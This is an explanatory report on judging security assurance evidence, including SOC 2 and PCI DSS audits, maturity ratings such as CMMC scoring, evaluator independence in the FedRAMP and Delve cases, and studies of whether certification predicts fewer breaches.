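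The next thing to check is the period the audit covers. ANS Group's report runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025, so a customer who signed a contract in spring 2026 would have no audit evidence from it about the months after July 2025. Providers often cover such a gap with a letter from management, which no auditor has tested. A PCI DSS attestation is closer to a point-in-time assessment. In *Council CTO on Verizon’s Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2017), Troy Leach, then the Council's chief technology officer, said that compliance confirms the necessary processes exist "for that moment in time".

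Exceptions are the cases in which a control failed the auditor's test. They appear among the test results, and Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report* notes that management's replies may appear in a separate section. A report with a favourable opinion may still contain exceptions, if the auditor judged them too minor to change the conclusion. If the provider closed two former employees' accounts late, the customer should ask whose they were, because an administrator's account is much more dangerous than a receptionist's. Compensating controls in a PCI DSS report deserve the same attention.

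The payroll provider probably rents computers from a cloud company, and its SOC 2 report may "carve out" that supplier, so the auditor doesn't test the supplier's controls. The customer then needs the cloud company's own audit report as well. The AICPA's model for a report with a carve-out, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*, also allows for controls that customers must operate themselves, such as telling the provider promptly when an employee leaves.

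PCI DSS has a similar gap. A company must monitor its suppliers' compliance at least once a year, but the suppliers needn't comply. Only a supplier that carries out one of the requirements on the company's behalf must show that it meets that requirement.

Finally, the customer should find out whether anyone tested the system by attacking it. Requirement 11 of PCI DSS includes vulnerability scans and penetration tests. The SOC 2 criteria don't require a penetration test, although many providers commission one. If there was a test, the customer should ask where the testers started and how long they spent. Testers who begin on the open internet may learn nothing about what an intruder with a stolen staff login could do.

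### Target, certified in September and robbed in November

The security company Trustwave certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013, according to *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy* (Mulligan, 2014). Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, explained in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2014) that this meant meeting about 300 requirements. Intruders apparently entered the network on 12 November, less than eight weeks later. They took data from about 40 million payment cards, and names and contact details for up to 70 million people.

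The thieves got into Target's network with a supplier's login. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, identifies the supplier as Fazio Mechanical, a refrigeration contractor that used the network for billing and project management. The thieves reportedly stole the login at least two months before the breach, so they may already have had it when Trustwave certified Target.

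PCI DSS required a second login factor for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of Target's payment system. A former Target manager said the company rarely asked small contractors for a second factor.

The intruders installed software on the cash registers to copy card data from memory before Target's systems encrypted it. A detection system Target had bought raised urgent alerts when the intruders installed other software to send the data out, but the security team did not act on them. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

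Public accounts do not establish how the intruders got from the billing system to the registers, but it may not have been difficult. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, obtained the confidential results. The testers started inside the network and found nothing limiting their access to any system. They reached checkout registers in one store by taking over a deli meat scale in another. Staff were not following Target's password policy, and the testers cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords within a week. Target also had a thorough vulnerability scanning programme, but staff fixed the flaws it found late or not at all. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine.

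In February 2014, Verizon's testers also tried to break in from the internet and failed. Target had begun to repair its defences by then, so the result doesn't show how well the network would have resisted an attack the previous November. A buyer who saw only that external test would not have learned how exposed the registers had been to anyone already inside the network.

Trustwave may have missed these weaknesses, Target may have let controls lapse after September, or the assessment may have left out systems that mattered. The public record doesn't show which. A lapse alone seems unlikely to explain the weaknesses, since a large company doesn't usually acquire that many weak passwords and lose all its internal barriers in three months. The assessment's scope is plausibly part of the explanation. Under the Council's current rule, even the meat scale would have been in scope, because someone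 who controlled it could reach the registers.

### How long compliance lasts

Many companies let controls lapse after an audit. Verizon (2015) announced that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant with PCI DSS less than a year after validation. In the same announcement, Verizon said that nearly 80% of companies failed interim assessments, so the 29% seems to be a separate measure and may not be comparable with later figures.

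The later figures come from interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one. Nearly all the companies had passed a previous assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives two results for each year:

| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
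| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The first column shows the share of companies with every control in place, so a company missing a single control counts as failing. That share halved between 2019 and 2023. Over the same period the average company came closer to full compliance, and by 2023 it had more than 95% of its controls, as the second column shows. An attacker may need only one gap, so which control is missing matters more than the percentage.

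Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. The sample also seems to have been small, since the 2023 percentages for the twelve requirements all correspond to whole numbers of companies out of 63. A few companies could therefore have changed the total noticeably. Verizon's clients were mostly large firms, at least in the earlier reports. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

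The totals varied, but in every year from 2014 to 2023 the fewest companies fully met Requirement 11, regular testing of systems and networks. In 2023, only 47.6% did. These controls produce evidence about attacks, so a customer should be least willing to rely on an old attestation for them.

### The case for a minimum list

Much of what companies neglect is basic. In *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* (Weiss, 2015), Rodolphe Simonetti, who directed Verizon's compliance services, said companies were failing at "Security 101": maintaining firewalls, installing patches and carrying out regular tests.

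Defenders of PCI DSS argue that a list is needed because patching is dull work that customers can't see, and a company gains little commercially by doing it well. An assessment that the card brands can require gives managers a deadline and helps security staff argue for a budget. Leach told Goodspeed that the standard covers the essentials of data security, and saw progress in the 2016 figures, which showed that just over half of companies had every control in place at the interim stage.

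Target's breach supports this defence more than it first appears to. The list is meant to eliminate default passwords and missing patches, and enforcing it would have made the intruders' job harder. The failure was probably in the checking or the upkeep, which a better list would not have fixed.

The objection is that companies treat the minimum as the target. Verizon reports that most organisations implement only what the standard explicitly specifies and produce only the minimum evidence, often to save money. This is still an improvement for a small shop that would otherwise do nothing, but it is less reassuring at a large retailer, where attackers will look for whatever the standard left out.

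Greg Buzek, a retail analyst who spoke at the same event as Simonetti, preferred to make stolen card numbers worthless by using encryption and tokens, which are stand-ins for the real number. Chip cards also help, because a thief who copies the number still lacks the chip. Target already planned to adopt chip cards, and after the breach it brought the $100 million project forward by more than six months.

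## Reading a maturity rating

Unlike a compliance audit, a maturity assessment usually produces a number. For example, a software supplier may be rated "at level 3", or a defence contractor may score 105 out of 110. Like certificates, these numbers are based mostly on process evidence, even though they look more like measurements of security.

### From software quality to security

Maturity models began as a way for a government to judge its contractors. In August 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University started work on one, because the US government wanted a method for assessing the firms that wrote its software. This became the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, in *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*, write that version 1.1 drew on more than six years of experience with improving software processes and on the comments of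 hundreds of reviewers. It has five levels:

| Level | Name | How the organisation works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Results depend on individuals, and there are few stable procedures |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managers plan and track each project and control changes to it |
| 3 | Defined | All projects follow versions of one written process |
| 4 | Managed | Managers measure the process and the product, and act on the figures |
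| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to prevent defects and improve the process |

An organisation reaches a level only when it meets every goal for that level and the levels below it, so one weak area holds down the whole rating. An assessor who awards level 3 confirms that the organisation's projects share a written process, so the next project should go much like the last. The rating doesn't cover any particular program. A company that never thinks about attackers could reach level 5 and consistently produce insecure software. That would be true even if higher levels go with fewer defects, a link researchers have tried to establish.

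The Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model (SSE-CMM) applied the same idea to security work. The US National Security Agency sponsored it in the 1990s, and it later became the international standard ISO/IEC 21827. It covers activities such as assessing threats, finding vulnerabilities and verifying that a system meets its security needs. Assessors give each activity its own level, from "performed informally" to "continuously improving". The resulting profile is more useful than a single grade because a reader can see, for example, that a firm is at level 3 for writing down its security needs and level 1 for checking that it has met them.

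A level 3 rating for finding vulnerabilities means that staff follow a standard written procedure when they look for them. The rating doesn't measure how many they find, and a level 1 team with one very good tester might find more than a level 3 team.

### What firms do and what they should do

Two later models cover software security in particular, and a reader needs to know which one produced a rating because they answer different questions.

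The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) dates from 2008. The *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) from Black Duck, the security company that now publishes the model, calls it descriptive, meaning that it records what firms do. Assessors interview a firm's staff and note which of more than 120 activities the firm carries out. The firm can then compare itself with the other participants. The latest edition had 111 participants, according to TechIntelPro's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026). BSIMM also sorts its activities into levels, but by how common they are. Level 3 activities are the ones few firms have taken up, and they aren't necessarily more effective than level 1 activities.

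A high BSIMM count therefore means that a firm does many of the same things as other firms with security programmes. If those firms share a blind spot, the comparison won't reveal it. Black Duck (2026) announced that the latest edition was the first to leave the framework's structure unchanged, and took this as a sign that good practice has settled. That may be right, but TechIntelPro reports that the same edition found AI to be the dominant force reshaping security work, so one might have expected the list to change.

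The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is prescriptive. It sets out what a good programme should contain in 15 practices, each with three levels of increasing ambition. A firm answers a questionnaire about how widely it carries out each activity. It earns 1 point for an activity that covers most or all of its applications, 0.5 for at least half, 0.25 for some and 0 for none. The points add up to a score between 0 and 3 for each practice, and the overall score is the average of the practice scores.

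A firm can score well on SAMM by following the model's recommendations, even if few other firms do. In both models, though, the assessor asks about the firm's security work and doesn't attack its software.

### Scoring a defence contractor

The US Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020 to check that its contractors can protect sensitive information. Despite its name, the current version is closer to a compliance audit with a score. Its three levels depend mainly on how sensitive the information is and how much protection it needs, not on how well established the contractor's practices are. Level 1 has 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110, taken from a NIST standard, and applies to "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. Level 3 adds 24 more.

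*CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for the Level 2 score. A contractor starts with 110 points. For each requirement it doesn't meet, it loses five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect.

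Two requirements allow partial credit. A contractor loses five points if nobody needs a second factor to log in, but only three if remote users and administrators need one and other users don't. It also loses five points for not encrypting the information, but only three for using encryption that isn't validated under FIPS, the American government's standards. So three points depend on whether the contractor bought a certified encryption product.

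| Deduction for each missing requirement | Number of requirements | Points lost if all are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 |
| 5, or 3 with partial credit | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| None (the system security plan) | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **110** | **313** |

The system security plan, which describes the contractor's systems, carries no points because an assessor can't complete the assessment without it. The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − 313 = −203.

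A contractor needs to meet all 110 requirements for final status. According to eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), it can get conditional status with at least 88 points, 80% of the maximum, if it has a plan to close the remaining gaps, which it must do within 180 days. The plan can include only one-point gaps and the three-point gap for unvalidated encryption, but five of the one-point requirements can't be deferred.

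A contractor gets no status if it requires a second login factor only from remote users and administrators, even if it has no other gaps and so scores 107. A contractor with 22 of the minor gaps scores 88 and gets conditional status.

A contractor can score the full 110 without having every safeguard in place. Assessors count a requirement as met if it doesn't apply to the contractor, if the security plan describes a permanent exception to it, or if the contractor is making documented progress on fixing a temporary deficiency.

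### Two contractors with 105 points

Suppose two contractors, Alder and Birch, both make parts for military aircraft and hold controlled drawings of them. Alder meets every requirement except one, because it lets everyone log in without a second factor. It loses five points and scores 105.

Birch requires a second factor from everyone but has five one-point gaps. It shows no warning notice at login, doesn't lock idle screens, allows unlimited wrong password attempts, lets staff reuse old passwords, and has never tested its plan for responding to a break-in. Birch also scores 105, but unlike Alder, it can get conditional status while it fixes these gaps.

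Which company is easier to break into depends partly on how it stores its drawings. Alder looks easier at first, since a thief could log in with one employee's stolen password, and whoever set the weights presumably had this kind of attack in mind. But if Alder keeps its drawings on four computers in a locked room, with no connection to the outside, a stolen password is of little use to an outsider. Now suppose Birch keeps its drawings on 300 laptops, and an employee logs in properly and then opens a malicious attachment. The second factor doesn't help, and the people who have to respond have never practised, so Birch looks like the easier target. If the two companies swapped layouts, Alder would probably look easier again, and both would still score 105.

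The total leaves out these differences because the weights are the same for every contractor, however its network is arranged. Each gap is also counted separately, even when one makes another worse. Unlimited password guesses matter more at a company whose staff reuse old passwords, but Birch loses just one point for each. The Level 2 list doesn't require a penetration test, so neither score measures how long an attacker would need.

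Assessors give some equipment very little scrutiny. For example, a computer-controlled milling machine may hold a copy of the drawing for the part it is cutting. The rule classes such machines as "specialized assets", which a contractor can't fully secure, and Level 2 assessors review only what the security plan says about them. For ordinary computers that could hold controlled information but aren't supposed to, assessors also start from the plan. If something raises doubts, they may make a limited check, as long as it doesn't materially lengthen the assessment or add to its cost.

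### The suspended second phase

A CMMC score that a customer sees today probably comes from the contractor's own assessment. The regulation has four phases, each starting a year after the previous one. In Phase 1, contracts mostly call for self-assessments. Phase 2 would have made certification by an outside assessor a normal condition for many contracts from 10 November 2026.

The Department of War suspended Phase 2 of CMMC on 13 July 2026 (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. The department also suspended the later milestones, but Phase 1 remains in force. *Department of Defense suspends CMMC Phase II implementation and seeks industry input*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that contracting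 offices may now require only self-assessments.

The department asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, and that Davies wanted a programme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time. But it isn't clear that the assessments were the main expense. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security firm's summary of press reports, notes that respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. For years, many had been under contract to meet the underlying requirements. If some of them paid for the work because they expected an outside assessment, that is an argument for requiring one.

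Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined several possible steps. One, according to Hive Systems, was a narrower restart of Phase 2, but the department had not approved it.

### Ratings pursued for their own sake

An organisation that mainly wants a particular maturity rating can often get it without improving much. A reader with access to the evidence behind the rating can look for signs of this.

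Policies are the easiest evidence to produce for an assessor. CMMC assessors must reject drafts and working papers, but a contractor can still finish and approve a policy the week before they arrive, so the dates are worth checking. If managers approved every policy in the same month and nobody has revised one since, the organization probably wrote them for the assessment. Records that staff produce as they work, such as the ticket for closing a leaver's account, are harder to fake in bulk and are better evidence of what people do.

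Another sign is a long list of practices that nobody has tested. CMMC's weights do little to discourage this. A contractor that can't handle a security incident loses five points, while one that has a response plan but has never tested it loses only one. A BSIMM interviewer can record that a firm reviews its code without finding out what the reviewers missed. For any practice that matters, the reader should ask when someone last tested it and what went wrong.

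Averages are the most suspect maturity ratings because they can hide a weak area. A firm that scores 3 on SAMM for training its developers and 0 for security testing averages 1.5 over the two, the same as a firm that scores 1.5 on both. The first firm could raise its overall score every year by improving in other areas while still releasing untested software. The CMM avoids this by rating an organisation at the level of its weakest area, and SSE-CMM does so by reporting the levels separately. A customer who receives only an average should ask for the individual scores.

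### Ratings as a guide to improvement

Defenders of maturity models can accept most of this, because they see the rating mainly as a tool for the organisation itself. In *Capability maturity model, version 1.1*, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) say they designed the CMM to help developers choose strategies for improving their processes. Black Duck makes a similar case for BSIMM, which it says is not a roadmap, a checklist or a compliance framework. A firm can use an assessment to see where it stands, decide which activities to take up next and justify the budget for them. It can then repeat the assessment to track its progress.

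This is a good argument, though a limited one. A security manager with forty things to fix and money for ten needs a way to order them, and a rough ranking by experienced people is better than fixing whatever came up last. The firm also avoids the problem that Alder and Birch pose for an outsider, because it can see the individual gaps and knows its own network's layout. Comparing this year's score with last year's is safer than comparing two companies, if the scope and scoring rules are unchanged.

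The order in which managers fix gaps depends on whether they follow the weights or just try to raise the total. Alder's managers would start with a second factor for administrators and remote users, which recovers two of their five points, and then extend it to everyone else. A contractor with both Alder's gap and Birch's five minor ones could gain five points by fixing either the one or the five, and the minor fixes would probably be cheaper. CMMC's rule against deferring the heavier requirements removes some of the temptation to choose the minor fixes, since those alone would not earn the contractor a status.

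## Checking who chose and paid the evaluator

A defence contractor that scores its own security has a reason to be generous. An outside evaluator has less reason to be, but under the Common Criteria, SOC 2 and many other schemes, the organisation being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator. How much to trust a certificate therefore depends partly on what the evaluator stood to lose by being strict.

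### How strict laboratories lose business

Some early product testers worked for the people who would pay if a product failed, and who therefore wanted defects found early. William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories in 1894, and according to Anderson and Fuloria it began by testing products such as fire doors and extinguishers for insurers.

A firewall vendor that commissions a Common Criteria evaluation wants a certificate, ideally quickly. Murdoch and colleagues point out that it will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or works faster. If one laboratory sends back unclear design documents and another accepts them, the vendor will choose the second, and the first will lose work until it relaxes its standards or leaves the market. Standards can fall this way without anyone being dishonest. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards do complain of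 losing business.

The designers of the Common Criteria expected this problem, so the national authority reviews each evaluation and can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Anderson and Fuloria had not found one either, no matter how many flaws people later discovered in the products a laboratory had passed.

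Authorities have their own reason to avoid disciplining a laboratory, since doing so casts doubt on the scheme. Anderson and Fuloria give an example from the late 1990s, when the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government let the French prevail rather than challenge the work of a laboratory it had licensed, and road safety suffered somewhat.

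### When somebody else bears the loss

In economics, moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. A driver with full insurance has little reason to lock the car, so insurers make the driver pay the first part of any claim. Certification schemes seldom make the evaluator share the loss in this way. The laboratory has usually collected its fee long before anyone breaks into the product, and the person who loses money may have had no say in the evaluation.

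Anderson and Fuloria's main example is bank cards. When customers disputed a payment, banks in some countries replied that the chip-and-PIN system was secure, so the customer must have been careless or complicit. A bank that can pass its losses on to customers has less reason to prevent fraud. British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the system came in, but other things also changed in those years, so the rise only weakly supports the argument. Murdoch and colleagues add that banks ask courts to rely on certification while often withholding the reports. Without them, the customer's expert can't check whether the evaluators considered the kind of fraud in dispute.

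Shifting liability can also deter buyers. European law presumed that a signature from a certified electronic device was valid, so the device's owner could face unlimited liability for a signature somebody else had made. Businesses and consumers mostly declined to buy these devices.

Anderson and Fuloria think the owners of power stations and factories should drive certification, because these owners bear the loss when sabotage stops production and know their equipment well. They think the owners could reasonably have several certifiers to choose from. Competition between evaluators lowers standards when the customer wants an easy pass, but it may raise them when the customer wants to find faults.

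They doubt that regulating the certifiers would help. Putting a government in charge of evaluation also has drawbacks, as the National Security Agency's slow evaluations in the 1980s showed. For cloud services, the US government has since tried a mixed approach in which the supplier pays an assessor and government staff review the result.

### GCC High, authorised after five years of questions

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that each US agency doesn't have to repeat the whole review. In March 2026 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described how FedRAMP handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's online office software for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom stayed anonymous.

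The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product reached FedRAMP's reviewers that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved from server to server and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that didn't show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. The reviewers supplied a template but never received the detail they wanted, even for email.

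John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, told ProPublica that something was always missing because there was no standard for such drawings. He called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share the information. FedRAMP could have specified what it wanted sooner, but its reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

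Microsoft had hired Coalfire and then Kratos as its assessors. A former reviewer says that in 2020 both firms told FedRAMP privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information for a proper assessment. Kratos recommended GCC High in its official assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to talk to it in confidence, because they might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. This helped FedRAMP's staff, but anyone who had only the official report could be missing the assessor's most serious doubts.

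FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have ended in the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with that decision. It "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and doesn't regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. Microsoft says it knows of no back channel. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors with concerns should record them as formal findings.

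In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation. Chinese state hackers had recently stolen officials' emails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorised, and FedRAMP's interim director believed the White House would support a firm line.

At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of Kratos and the Justice Department. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High, agreed. Bergin later told ProPublica that FedRAMP decides who the auditors are, so it should take up any objection to their answers with them. That is a fair complaint about how the programme divides the work, but if FedRAMP had agreed, the only checks left would have been an assessor that Microsoft paid and a department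 that already depended on the product. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring was unconnected to her earlier decisions.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. Microsoft says that it never received the team's criticisms and that it has met the conditions.

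Paying the assessor explains only part of this. Microsoft didn't pay FedRAMP's reviewers, and their findings were harsh, but by the end they felt unable to refuse authorisation. Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and defence contractors were buying it too, so every month of delay made a refusal more disruptive. A supplier whose product is already in use can therefore get its authorisation even if its evidence doesn't satisfy the reviewers.

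An agency that relies on the FedRAMP authorisation alone has little reason to believe that GCC High's encryption is sound. The missing diagrams don't show that the encryption is weak, though, and ProPublica doesn't report a break-in. The Justice Department saw the service as an improvement on the government's old data centres, and it may have been right. The General Services Administration now says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risks themselves, but agencies often lack the staff to do so.

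### Delve and the near-identical reports

FedRAMP at least had reviewers who questioned the assessor's work. A customer who receives a supplier's SOC 2 report usually has only that report, and a worthless audit may look normal when there are no others to compare it with.

Delve, an American start-up, promised to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days instead of months. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company offered AI agents to collect evidence and write reports, and that one of its founders claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026. That March, some former customers shared their doubts with each other. They described signing a pack of template documents and doing very little actual work to become "compliant" in *Delve*, which they published under the pseudonym DeepDelver.

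DeepDelver also accused Delve of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) lists the allegations that Delve fabricated compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign firms. WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, gives DeepDelver's figures in its post *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 allegedly shared the same standard text. All 259 Type 2 reports allegedly had the same auditor's conclusion, word for word, and the same grammatical mistake. DeepDelver also alleged that the conclusions had been written before the clients supplied any evidence.

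Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. The company says it only prepares material, while independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports. Customers can bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. Delve says shared standards naturally produce similar reports, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit, not fake evidence. In April the founders called the posts a smear campaign by "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

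Delve has a point that identical wording in SOC 2 opinions proves little, because the opinions follow a set form, and two small software companies may well have similar controls. Identical test results would be much harder to explain. By Delve's own account, customers also receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, which is a little awkward for its defence. The draft may contain only background about the company, but a reader would want to know whether it already included test results.

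Even if every auditor in Delve's network was honest, the arrangement gave them a reason to please Delve as well as the customer. A customer who hires an auditor directly might bring it one job a year, while a platform can bring it hundreds. An auditor who slowed down a platform that sold speed could expect fewer jobs from it.

### LiteLLM's compromise and the lawsuits

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, which makes software that connects other programs to AI models. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. DigitalToday, a Korean news site that drew on reporting by TechCrunch, says LiteLLM obtained its certifications through Delve.

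On 24 March 2026, days after the accusations became public, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where they stayed up for about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how they think it happened. LiteLLM's release process ran a security scanner called Trivy without fixing its version, so it ran one that attackers had tampered with. The scanner shared an environment with the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the attackers took and used.

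The damage spread to companies that used the software. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor was not itself a Delve customer.

The evidence doesn't show that a proper audit would have prevented the compromise. A careful auditor might have objected to long-lived credentials sitting where every tool could read them, but an honest SOC 2 auditor could have accepted the controls LiteLLM chose without looking at how it pinned the version of a scanner. LiteLLM's certificates didn't protect its users, but we can't tell from the compromise whether the audits behind them were genuine.

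In at least one lawsuit, plaintiffs try to connect the two. ComplianceHub describes an amended class action that two plaintiffs filed in federal court in Texas on 5 April 2026 against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that LiteLLM displayed the resulting certifications to users such as Mercor. As of April 2026, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable. Three other suits over the breach named only Mercor.

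Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. LiteLLM instead moved to a rival platform, Vanta, and said it would choose its own auditor. It has since finished the process, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The auditor is now separate from the platform, but LiteLLM still selects and pays the auditor.

The accounting profession has responded through peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't mention Delve, warns about firms whose SOC 2 audits have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such audits don't meet professional standards. One file often won't reveal the problem, so a reviewer who suspects it may compare about five. But an accounting firm also selects its own peer reviewer (AICPA,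 2026), so the reviewer can have the same conflict of interest as the auditor. The AICPA partly addresses this by having specialists re-examine some of the reviewers' work.

### Four questions about independence

A provider almost always selects the evaluator for its own SOC 2 report, so the payroll provider's customer should ask how the provider chose. If a compliance platform recommended the auditor, the customer should also ask how much of the auditor's other work comes from that platform. Wispr Flow, another former Delve customer, says in *Our path to a new, independent audit* that it assessed whether a new auditor was independent of Wispr Flow's new compliance platform before signing with the firm.

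The customer should then ask who can remove the evaluator. The provider can replace a strict auditor next year without giving a reason, so somebody else needs the power to remove a lax one and needs to have used it at least once. If a licensing authority has never revoked a licence, its laboratories may be excellent, or it may be reluctant to discredit its own scheme.

To judge an evaluator's work, customers need to see the full report. The British banks' trade association kept even the name of the laboratory that had evaluated some PIN-entry devices secret, so outsiders couldn't hold the laboratory to account. A badge on a supplier's website gives a customer no way to judge the work behind it. A large company probably holds dozens of SOC 2 reports from different suppliers, so it can compare two by the same auditor and check whether the tests and results differ where the suppliers' businesses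 differ.

It is hardest to find out how much a refusal would have hurt the certifier. It helps to know how many customers were already using the product when the certifier decided, and how many applicants the certifier has ever turned down. Buyers can make a refusal less harmful. If agencies had waited for FedRAMP's decision before moving their data to GCC High, a refusal would have disrupted Microsoft's sales but very little government work.

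## Testing whether certification predicts fewer or milder failures

Even a strict, independent evaluator may be checking things that make little difference to whether anyone breaks in. A researcher could test this by comparing break-ins at a thousand certified firewalls and a thousand similar uncertified ones over the same year. The sample has to be large because a single firewall could go a year without a break-in whether or not certification helps. Studies even close to this are rare, and the figures that certification schemes advertise tend to come from weaker comparisons.

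### What a fair test needs

The researcher first has to decide what counts as a failure, preferably before seeing any results. Buyers care most about break-ins, but victims often hide them or never notice. Published vulnerabilities are easier to count, though many never lead to an attack. Insurance claims record real losses, but only at insured firms that file them.

The next requirement is a comparison group of uncertified or lower-rated cases, which the researcher follows for the same length of time. Each case must go into its group before the failure happens. The hardest part is allowing for who chose to be certified, as this invented example shows:

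| | Firms with security staff | Firms without | Total breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified firms | 900 firms, 9 breaches | 100 firms, 7 breaches | 16 |
| 1,000 uncertified firms | 200 firms, 2 breaches | 800 firms, 56 breaches | 58 |

Suppose certification has no effect on breaches. A firm with security staff has a 1% chance of a breach and a firm without them has a 7% chance, whether or not it is certified. But firms with security staff are much more likely to get certified, so the scheme's owner could truthfully announce that certified firms have a 72% lower breach rate. A researcher who knew which firms had security staff could compare certified and uncertified firms within each group. But datasets rarely record other differences, such as how much managers care about security.

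### Assurance levels and known vulnerabilities

The largest test of the Common Criteria is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), from Masaryk University in Brno. The researchers collected the public documents for 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them active and the rest archived. They then looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities (CVEs), which lists the products and versions each one affects.

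Their software matched a certificate to a database entry if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. Of the certified products, 362 had at least one known vulnerability, and together they had 3,114.

The researchers left smartcards out of the analysis because they had found only two distinct vulnerabilities among all the certified cards, one of them the serious ROCA flaw, and concluded that the smartcard industry mostly reports its flaws elsewhere. This was sensible, but it removed most of the products with high ratings. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smartcards make up 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about the kind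 of product for which high assurance levels are most common.

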